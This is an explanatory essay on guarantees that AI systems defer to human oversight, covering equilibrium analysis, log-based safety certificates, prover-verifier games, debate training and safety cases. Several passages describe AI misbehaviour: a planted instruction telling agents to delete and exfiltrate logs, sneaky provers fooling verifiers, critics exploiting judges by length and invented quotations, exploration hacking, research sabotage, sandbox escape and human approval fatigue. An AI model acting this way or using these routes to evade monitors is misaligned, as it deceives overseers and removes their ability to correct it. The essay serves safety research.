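The variables that determine how an AI will learn next are also hard to observe. An auditor can estimate how often a model asks, but two models that ask equally often may respond differently to the same training because their weights or training histories differ. The human's learning rule is even harder to observe. The floor argument assumes only the direction in which the human adjusts, but even that assumption can be wrong if people become less attentive after a long time without incidents.

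Allowing for every possibility may leave no safe states. In the original ask/oversee game, a human who always trusts lets every unsafe proposal through, so no state qualifies if the AI must be safe whatever the human does. In the staffing example, allowing for an AI that learns up to twice as fast means the human must start before resistance passes 0.2% rather than 1.5%. Allowing for ten times the speed lowers that limit to about 2 in 10 billion.

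Adding a fallback action can restore a safe region. Suppose that in ask/oversee, a request that nobody reviews cancels the proposal, and both players lose 1. An AI that always asks is then safe whatever the human does. Asking also gives the AI a better payoff whether the human trusts or oversees. If the human trusts, the AI loses 1.1 by asking and 10 by playing, and if the human oversees, asking is better by 9.9. The AI therefore learns to ask even without a guaranteed minimum level of human oversight. But cancelling has to be safe, which is why Pandya and colleagues train a recovery policy instead of stopping a moving car.

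### A certificate from logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) combines a fallback action, a simple description of the agent's behaviour, and a probabilistic guarantee. The description replaces the agent's full transcript with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether it has permission to write files and whether it has received confirmation. The fallback action, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a human.

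The engineer lists the possible results of each type of tool call and estimates their probabilities from logs. Because these estimates are uncertain, the method considers every set of probabilities within a distance β of them, where

β = √[(2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)].

Here n is how many times an action has been observed in a given state, k the number of possible results, R the number of state–action pairs and δ the allowed chance of error. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The method then works backwards, as in a Hamilton–Jacobi computation, assuming the worst permitted actions and the worst probabilities within β. It keeps forbidding actions until the chance of harm within the task is below a chosen limit.

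The resulting certificate covers every agent that takes only permitted actions, even if it is still learning or randomises. A developer can therefore replace the model without recomputing the certificate, as long as the environment, the tools and the definition of harm stay the same. This avoids a problem with the basin argument, where a new model could start outside the basin.

Baheri and Wei tested one filter in a simulated file system with a scripted agent and six language-model configurations. In some episodes, a hidden instruction told the agent to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the share of episodes that ended unsafely ranged from 0% to 84.7% across the agents. With it, none of 1,050 episodes was unsafe. One small model completed 38.7% of its tasks with the filter, up from 3.3% without it, because after being blocked it went back for the confirmation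 it had skipped. The logs used for certification contained no examples of the hazards. A method that treated unseen results as impossible certified zero risk from the same logs, but an adversarial agent then caused harm every time.

Using logs alone to rule out very rare harm takes an enormous amount of data. With two possible results, 100 state–action pairs and 95% confidence, 4,000 observations leave each probability uncertain by about 3.2 percentage points. For a call that could lead directly to harm but never has, reducing that uncertainty to one in a million would take about 4 trillion observations. Until then, the method has to forbid the call or accept a higher limit on the probability of harm.

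The certificate also depends on the chosen facts capturing everything in the transcript that affects what happens next. If the probabilities can differ by up to η between transcripts with the same facts, the bound on risk over T calls grows by up to Tη/2. For ten calls and a limit of 5%, η must therefore be below 1%, even with unlimited data. Baheri and Wei's statistical test detected the problem when they removed the fact about confirmation, but they stress that passing such a test doesn't prove that a set of facts is sufficient.

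Their assumptions also require the environment to respond to each action with fixed probabilities. In the file system, each read brings confirmation half the time. If confirmation came from a person who gradually learned to approve almost everything, the old logs would no longer reflect how that person responds, and the certificate would no longer be justified, even though no agent had broken the filter's rules.

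## Measuring whether people and trained systems have settled

Before relying on past logs or an equilibrium claim, an assessor needs to test whether the behaviour of the people and the AI has settled. Several tests exist, but the people and the AI can pass each one while their behaviour is still changing or after it has settled into something unsafe.

### Logging the rates

The simplest test is to log how often the AI defers and how often the human checks, and see whether those rates stop changing. If both players in the inspection example start at 50% and learn by exponential weights with a step size of 0.01, each cycle in their behavior lasts about 1,320 rounds. For about 590 consecutive rounds of each cycle, the AI resists less than 1% of the time.

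An assessor who logs 500 rounds within that stretch will see the AI resist about once. The two halves of the log show no trend, so the AI seems to have learned to defer, but fewer than 650 rounds later it resists 56% of the time.

The human's behaviour shows more clearly that play has not settled, because the checking rate falls from 69% to 0.7% over the same 590 rounds. But an assessor could easily mistake this for a healthy trend in which the human checks less because the AI has earned their trust. The assessor can tell a slow cycle from a trend only if the log covers more than one full cycle, and preferably several. With a step size of 0.001, a cycle takes about 13,200 rounds, and nobody knows the step size of a human overseer.

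### Training a fresh opponent

An assessor can also try to measure how much each player would gain by switching strategies. The usual method is to freeze one player and train a new opponent against it. At the end of the quiet stretch, an AI trained against the frozen human would learn to resist every time and earn about 0.97 per round, while the current AI earns about 0.01. An assessor who read only the log would see 500 rounds of deferrals and miss this problem.

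*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied the method to an AI that plays liar's poker, a bluffing game. Because the frozen AI no longer adapts, the new opponent faces an ordinary single-player learning problem and can use a small network. The researchers trained a separate opponent for each seat, since the best way to exploit the AI might depend on who bids first. In a small three-player version, the opponent's winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round against the AI's later checkpoints.

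The gain that a trained opponent achieves is only a lower bound on what is possible, because a better opponent might find more. *Learning to Contest* (2026) measures how much a selfish agent can extract from a group of six agents that share a resource, on a scale where 6 means the group has no protection. When a freshly trained agent attacked, groups that had trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51, while groups that had trained against one fixed opponent scored between 1.90 and 2.24. But when competition for the resource was high, a crude agent that always claimed the resource extracted more than the trained attacker. The trained attacker had learned to back down when the group resisted, which made the group look safer than it was.

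Even a perfect version of this test would not detect an unsafe equilibrium such as play/trust, where no new opponent could gain anything.

### Restarting and perturbing

Restarting training from many initial policies can reveal other equilibria, but only if some of those policies lie in their basins of attraction. All ten runs of the tool-use experiment, for example, started with both players already cautious.

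The assessor can also disturb one player and see whether play returns. Suppose an AI in the ask/oversee example asks 99.9% of the time, and the human stops overseeing for 10,000 rounds as a test. The AI's rate of asking falls to about 4% if it learns by exponential weights with a step size of 0.01, but falls by only 0.002 percentage points if it learns by policy gradient with the same step size. The second AI has the same incentives as the first but responds to them more slowly, which makes it look firmly committed to asking.

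In the inspection example, a disturbance moves play onto a different loop. Each player's rate still passes through its old value twice per loop, so over a short observation the players can seem to have returned to equilibrium. Play/trust and ask/oversee both recover from small disturbances, so recovery is evidence of stability but not of safety.

### Prover–verifier games

The most careful tests of this kind on trained systems come from research on *prover–verifier games*. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which a weak but trusted network, the verifier, answers yes-or-no questions. A stronger, untrusted network, the prover, sends it messages and earns reward when the verifier answers yes, even when that answer is wrong. Ideally, the verifier learns to accept only messages it can check.

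Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the question. In only two versions, every equilibrium is a reliable way of checking answers. In both, the verifier commits to a strategy before seeing the question, and the prover then chooses its best response. This is called a *verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium*. If both players choose at the same time, there can also be a Nash equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover and neither player can establish a useful protocol alone.

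The prover and verifier networks were meant to reach a Stackelberg equilibrium, but the Stackelberg updates required too much computation, so the networks were trained with alternating gradient updates that aim for a Nash equilibrium. To test which kind they had reached, the verifier was frozen and attacked in two ways, by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly. In one task, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small cross in an image but could see only the part that the prover pointed to. Its *precision*, the share of its yes answers that were correct, was 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover had a precision of 0 against both attacks.

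The attacks test only the prover's side, but in this game that is nearly enough, because a verifier that makes no mistakes against the best possible prover has nothing to gain by changing its strategy. It remains uncertain whether the attacks came close to the best possible prover, and Anil and colleagues acknowledge that false proofs might exist that are hard to find. They also warn against measuring success by the verifier's accuracy during training, since the verifier may have learned to recognise some irrelevant feature of the prover's false messages. They add that deploying such a system before it has reached equilibrium could lead to unexpected behaviour.

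Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family solving school mathematics problems. One model played both a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that did so. The verifier was a much smaller model. The intended equilibrium was again the verifier-leading one. Kirchner and colleagues prove that it corresponds to perfect checking if provers can use any deterministic strategy, but say that training is not guaranteed to find it.

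To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new provers that were only ever sneaky and counted the training steps each needed to find an exploit. That number generally rose over five rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Against a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until the last round. This is good evidence that the verifiers became more robust, but an attack that fails within 8,000 steps might succeed with more.

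With a different reward for the provers, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell from the first round to the third and rose again from the fifth. An assessor who stopped after three rounds would have been misled into concluding that the verifier was getting weaker.

Both models also restart from their original weights each round, and the verifier trains on solutions from a mixture of all earlier provers. This is closer to fictitious play than to two players learning side by side, so steady results from round to round do not establish that continuous training would be steady too. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses the same restarts and mixtures to approximate its equilibrium but changes the prover's job. One model solves the problem, and others only translate the solution into a form the verifier can check, either faithfully or with a hidden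 error.

Including a sneaky prover changes the equilibrium. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) analyses an idealised game in which one model searches for evidence and another answers questions from it. With a sneaky searcher, the answering model has to set a meaningful standard for accepting evidence. Without one, the only equilibrium is a trivial one in which the searcher supplies the easiest evidence and the answering model sets its standard at zero. A pair at that equilibrium could pass every test for convergence and still be easy to deceive.

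### Neural interactive proofs

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) let the verifier question the prover over several turns. They prove that a pair of strategies in their game is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. The theorem requires players to minimise their worst-case errors, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error.

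In their larger experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day used GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug. The researchers fine-tuned the models for eight rounds and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. With the best two protocols, the verifier's accuracy was around 11% higher than that of a verifier trained alone.

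To approximate the worst case, Hammond and Adam-Day ran the trained models ten times on each program and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols did significantly better than the lone verifier. But this measure detects only near-certain failure. If a prover fools the verifier about a program half of the time, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 1 in 1,024. The test also used the prover from training, so it does not measure what a new prover could achieve. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that their training did not use the more advanced methods from their theory, and the results don't show that play reached the equilibrium in the theorem.

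Their experiment also shows how behaviour can settle without reaching an equilibrium. In one protocol, two provers argued opposite sides, and the verifier ended up rejecting almost everything. Fine-tuning used only the runs where the verifier was right. Because the verifier rarely accepted anything at the start, few of those runs contained an acceptance, and each round made acceptances rarer. An assessor who saw a steady rejection rate could have mistaken this for an equilibrium. Replacing some of the verifier's answers with the correct ones during training greatly reduced the problem.

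### Debate and adversarial training

In *debate*, AI systems argue in front of a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest tests so far. A model from Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, which stayed fixed during training, judged whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Kenton and colleagues wanted training to settle at a policy that wins by being right, because in practice nobody would have correct answers to tell them when to stop. They do not claim to have found an equilibrium.

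A stable win rate is poor evidence of settling, because the two roles may be improving at the same speed. One study therefore had solvers and critics from different points in training, up to 5% of the run apart, play each other. The solver kept improving against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic kept improving against a fixed solver until about 25%. After 40%, the results were fairly stable and showed no clear cycle. The solver's accuracy on new problems levelled off at about the same point. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a solver trained without a critic, and stayed near its peak while the other solver's accuracy declined.

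This is a better test than logging the win rate, but it can miss a slow cycle. Near the end of the quiet stretch in the inspection example, each player does only about 0.005 per round better than its own version from 66 rounds (5% of the loop) earlier, while a fresh AI that always resisted would gain 0.96. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to make training more stable, which would make any cycle about four times as long. Training a new critic against the final solver would be a useful further check.

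Training could also have settled on a much worse outcome. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think exploitation of the judge like this is probably the default result. Limits of up to 150 words stopped critics from exploiting length, but critics facing a judge that had been weakened further still learned to invent quotations.

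Other work reports less stability. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, training was markedly unstable and the defender received lower rewards. Safety results were also worse when the models trained on responses from their latest versions rather than from a slowly updated average of past versions, possibly because they overfitted to their opponent's most recent changes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator against a model that grades its reasoning. It proves convergence for an optimistic learning rule with regularisation, but leaves open whether large-scale training is stable.

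### How people's oversight changes

In all of these experiments, models played both sides. The best data on how people's oversight of an AI changes with experience come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found in early 2026 that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a move from approving each action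 to stepping in when something looks wrong.

If so, a log of approvals alone would exaggerate the decline in oversight. The figures also compare people with different amounts of experience, so they do not show that anyone changed. Suppose cautious users approve everything in 10% of sessions and confident users in 50%. If three quarters of new users are cautious but only a quarter of those who reach 750 sessions are, the average doubles from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic's text, reprinted by The Greek Courier, 2026) adds that some users may have been adjusting the default settings to their preferences.

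Changes in the product and its users can also distort a series over time. Latent Space, a newsletter, notes that the longest autonomous sessions grew from 25 minutes in September 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. Session length dipped when the number of users suddenly doubled, then recovered when Anthropic released a new model. In August 2026, the company scheduled a new default for several subscription plans that makes the agent ask for permission much less often (Mboizi, 2026, *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*), so approval rates from before and after that change are not comparable.

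Anthropic justified making auto mode the default in Claude Code partly by arguing that manual review can become a habit. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so a test with dangerous commands is more informative than that figure. According to the software vendor Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier blocked 89%. People caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably not just harder to spot. Anthropic had a product to promote, but the result fits the "approval fatigue" that its engineers had described earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

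A person who reviewed every command but caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones would be too weak a check to deter resistance in the inspection example, where 20% is needed. But people do not review everything this carelessly. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which they see before the work begins.

Such data can reveal drift in how people oversee an AI, but they can't show that people and the AI have reached an equilibrium. They do not include what people would gain by reviewing more or less, or how the AI would then behave. A steady approval rate could come from an equilibrium, a slow cycle or a default that nobody has changed. Larger samples do not solve this. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions per person.

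No published study appears to have followed the same people and an AI that keeps learning from their oversight for long enough to test whether the two converge. To run one, researchers would have to record every change to the model and its settings, and randomly vary the amount of oversight to see how each side responds. They would also need to plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions at regular intervals, because ordinary logs don't show what people miss. They would need about 105 planted actions at each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 17% and 5% at the usual 5% significance level.

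## Choosing a guarantee and stating it in a safety case

A developer who has proved one of these guarantees still has to explain what it covers and what it assumes about how the system will be used. Engineers do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers write them too. The simplest kind argues that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. If the system is capable of serious harm, that argument fails and the developer needs a guarantee about deference.

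### Six questions, in order

Choosing the right guarantee means answering six questions in order, because an early answer can rule out a guarantee that a later one would support.

1. Can one failure be irreversible? If so, a regret bound or an equilibrium claim is not enough, since both leave room for failures. The developer needs an invariant set that excludes the dangerous action completely, usually enforced by a safety filter. A set that only keeps the action rare will not do.
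2. Do harms add up? If people can repair each failure and the total damage is the sum of the parts, a regret bound limits the total. If several small failures can combine into a large one, the developer must also limit how many can occur close together.
3. Can the designer change the game? If the unsafe action can be made a mistake whatever the other player does, an all-equilibria proof is the best choice, because it doesn't depend on where learning starts or whether it converges.
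4. Can the developer control the starting policies? If so, an invariant set may work, and so may an equilibrium claim backed by a basin of attraction. Every new model or overseer has to meet the same starting condition.
5. Is the learning rule known? An equilibrium claim needs a rule that converges in this type of game. If the developer can only measure regret, an all-equilibria proof for coarse correlated equilibria is safer. If one player's learning is unknown, the guarantee must hold however that player behaves.
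6. Can the human commit to a minimum of checking? A binding commitment can leave a game with only one reasonable outcome, which makes an equilibrium claim much stronger and can also create an invariant set. Without a commitment, the guarantee has to hold at the lowest rate of checking that a tired overseer might reach.

Many systems will need a combination of guarantees. A payment assistant could use a filter to block large transfers that no bank can reverse, and a regret bound for the rest. The filter also improves the regret bound, which is proportional to the largest possible loss. Capping transfers at $100 instead of $100,000 makes the bound a thousand times smaller.

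Equilibrium analysis is worth doing before any of this, because it needs only a payoff table and finds bad incentives with little work. In the ask/oversee game, comparing a few payoffs reveals the play/trust equilibrium, which training runs that start with two cautious players may never reach. If a design has no safe equilibrium, at least one player gains by deviating from any safe behaviour that learning finds. Such a design is seldom worth pursuing unless something can keep the players from deviating, as the binding commitment to check does in the inspection example. Adding such a constraint changes the game, so the developer should work out its equilibria again.

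### A safety case based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, combine several of these guarantees. They consider a hypothetical, slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. They examine in detail the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

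The company trains the agent through debate, with a simulated human as the judge. The safety case then rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, so neither debater could gain much by adopting any other policy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, during deployment.
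4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim is an all-equilibria proof, and it is useless without the first. To support the first, Buhl and colleagues would show that a suitable pair of models exists, that training has stopped improving them, and that the point where it stopped is a global equilibrium rather than a local one. The last step is the weakest. As evidence that training can find a global equilibrium in a reasonable time, they cite the fact that computers can solve Stackelberg games quickly when all the strategies fit in a table, but the strategies in debate do not. They also have no good evidence that gradient descent will avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

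Buhl and colleagues think the main obstacle is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might always withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably. One suggestion is to freeze one debater and train the other further, as in the tests with fresh opponents. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably playing well. But its reward would also hold steady if the other debater were avoiding its own best strategies.

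For the third claim, the company keeps training the agent after deployment. A debate evaluates every answer and action, and the company retrains the models every k steps. This is Christiano's low-stakes argument with an allowance for an imperfect training signal. Over T decisions that can each lose at most ρ, the total shortfall is at most of order

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first term shrinks as a share of all decisions, but the second doesn't, because the agent keeps making mistakes at the rate ε′. With k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, the second term exceeds the first after about 100 million decisions, ignoring constants.

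The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions effective sabotage requires, a number Buhl and colleagues call Z. They assume that any error could contribute to sabotage, because nobody can tell which errors the judge would miss. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1%, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The average run then has 10 errors, fewer than the 30 needed, but an agent could concentrate its errors in some of the runs. Over 100 runs, the same rate allows 1,000 errors, enough to sabotage 33 runs and leave the others almost free of errors. The case therefore needs a limit on errors within each run. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for runs to coordinate, though Buhl and colleagues accept that copies of the same system might do so without communicating.

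The sketch answers some of the six questions better than others. The designers can choose the game, and they check every action. They know the learning rule but have no theorem that it reaches the right equilibrium. The first question is the hardest to answer because the agent might escape from the datacentre, which could take few bad actions and be impossible to undo. The sketch lists this threat but leaves it for a similar argument. According to the sketch, the third and fourth claims both fail in high-stakes settings, and the argument is not strong with current techniques.

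### What prover–estimator debate proves

Buhl and colleagues hoped to support the second claim with a protocol that was still unpublished. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes this protocol for dealing with *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

Suppose the prover, Alice, argues that a large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. The number is actually a product of two huge primes. Both debaters can quickly determine that a factor exists, but neither can find it. In earlier recursive protocols, her opponent Bob had to pick out the false claim, so he would usually lose. In the new protocol, Bob is an *estimator* who gives each claim a probability of being true. Alice then chooses one claim to examine further and earns reward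 only if she correctly predicts whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If there are q ranges, Bob can give each a 1/q chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where it is either, so she gains very little.

The protocol also needs arguments to be *stable*. If each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρδ of being wrong, for some fixed ρ. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority verdict is stable with ρ = 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, if three quantities are each small enough compared with

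ε/ρ^(d+1),

where d is the number of levels of subclaims. They are the debaters' distance from optimal play, the share of questions on which the argument is unstable, and the share on which Alice cannot answer all the subclaims.

With ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees correct answers more than 95% of the time. But it applies only if each of the three quantities is at most about 2.4 millionths, on a scale where the last round of the debate is worth up to 1, so training would have to get extremely close to equilibrium.

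The theorem also doesn't show how training would find Bob's strategy. The proof constructs it with an algorithm that requires the true answers, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out nobody could run. They establish that a good Bob exists and needs only moderately more computation than Alice, provided each claim has few subclaims. They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best response. They also suggest that developers can use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded. That works only if Bob is well trained, because a dishonest Alice can earn a high payoff against a weak Bob.

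In July 2026, a revision corrected an error in the main theorem that three new co-authors had found. The original definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. The revised protocol still rejects a correct argument if Alice can't find a stable way to break it down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. But rejecting correct arguments may make debate of little use for some questions that both debaters can answer.

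### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally, arguing that AI researchers have mostly used them to justify a system after building it, whereas engineers in established industries use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which plans for training to continue during deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had also proposed using safety cases for decisions about development, including training. But the debate sketch has no argument that the agent is safe before it reaches equilibrium.

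In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the guidelines would be enough but thought implementing them fully would be far better than current practice.

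An equilibrium claim can't support a safety case for training, because the players have not yet settled during training. A proof covering all equilibria has the same weakness unless a regret bound accompanies it. A regret bound covers training from the first step, but policy gradient may not satisfy one, and a bound on an average can still allow irreversible harm. The remaining option is an invariant set, a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside, and it must hold regardless of what the model has learned so far. A sandbox can provide one if no action the model takes inside the sandbox can get it out.

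OpenAI has moved in this direction. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company says it can't yet fully rely on alignment during training, so it relies heavily on sandboxing and on cutting training systems off from the internet. This kind of guarantee fails when the developer is wrong about how the sandbox works, as happened that September, when a model in training got online through a misconfigured network service. Developers therefore also need a fallback. A later report by IT之家 describes a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If an agent takes one action per second and a monitor needs a minute to raise the alarm, the agent can take up to 95 actions before it is stopped. The safety case has to show that these actions can't do irreversible damage.

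### One claim written four ways

A safety case for the ask/oversee system could state its claim about deference in any of four ways. All four assume that the payoff table is right and that people can repair the damage from an unsafe action.

As an equilibrium claim:

> Training has settled at ask/oversee, where the AI always asks and neither player gains by changing alone.

This assumes that the players have settled, and that they settled at this equilibrium rather than at play/trust. The claim is void if the AI starts playing in tests, if a new AI trained against the frozen human learns to play, or if the developer replaces either player. The fallback is to suspend the AI and retrain the pair from a start where both usually choose the safe action.

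As a regret bound:

> Over the first 10,000 steps, the AI fails to ask at most 59 times on average, so at most about 12 unsafe proposals go through.

The claim assumes that the human oversees every step, so a single step without oversight breaks its assumptions. It also assumes that the AI starts with even odds and learns by exponential weights, using a suitable step size and the average payoffs of both actions. More than 20 unsafe proposals would be strong evidence against the claim, since that would happen only about 1% of the time if the claim were true. Software should therefore stop the AI at the 21st unsafe proposal.

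An all-equilibria claim needs the redesigned game, in which the human's override stops half of the unsafe proposals that the AI makes without asking:

> In every coarse correlated equilibrium, the AI asks and the human oversees. If neither player's average regret exceeds 0.06 per step, the AI asks in at least 97.5% of steps on average.

The players may use any learning rules and need not converge. But if the human trusts the AI in more than about 1.2% of steps, the human's regret exceeds 0.06 and the 97.5% figure no longer holds. If tests show that the override stops fewer than 1% or more than 99% of these proposals, the first sentence is also false. The fallback is to suspend the AI whenever the override is not working.

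As an invariant set:

> At the start, the AI asks and the human oversees with probability at least 99% each. Neither probability falls below 99% during learning, and fewer than 0.4% of steps are unsafe.

This requires each player to shift only towards the action that is currently better, which a bored or tired human may not do. If the AI plays in 19 or more of 1,000 steps, the claim is probably false, because an AI that asks 99% of the time has less than a 1% chance of playing that often. As a fallback, software makes the AI ask and sends every proposal to a second overseer until both rates recover.

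If a single unsafe proposal could do irreversible harm, none of these claims would be enough. Even the three that limit unsafe actions during learning allow averages of about 12 to 40 in 10,000 steps. The developer would need software that holds every proposal until a reliable reviewer approves it.
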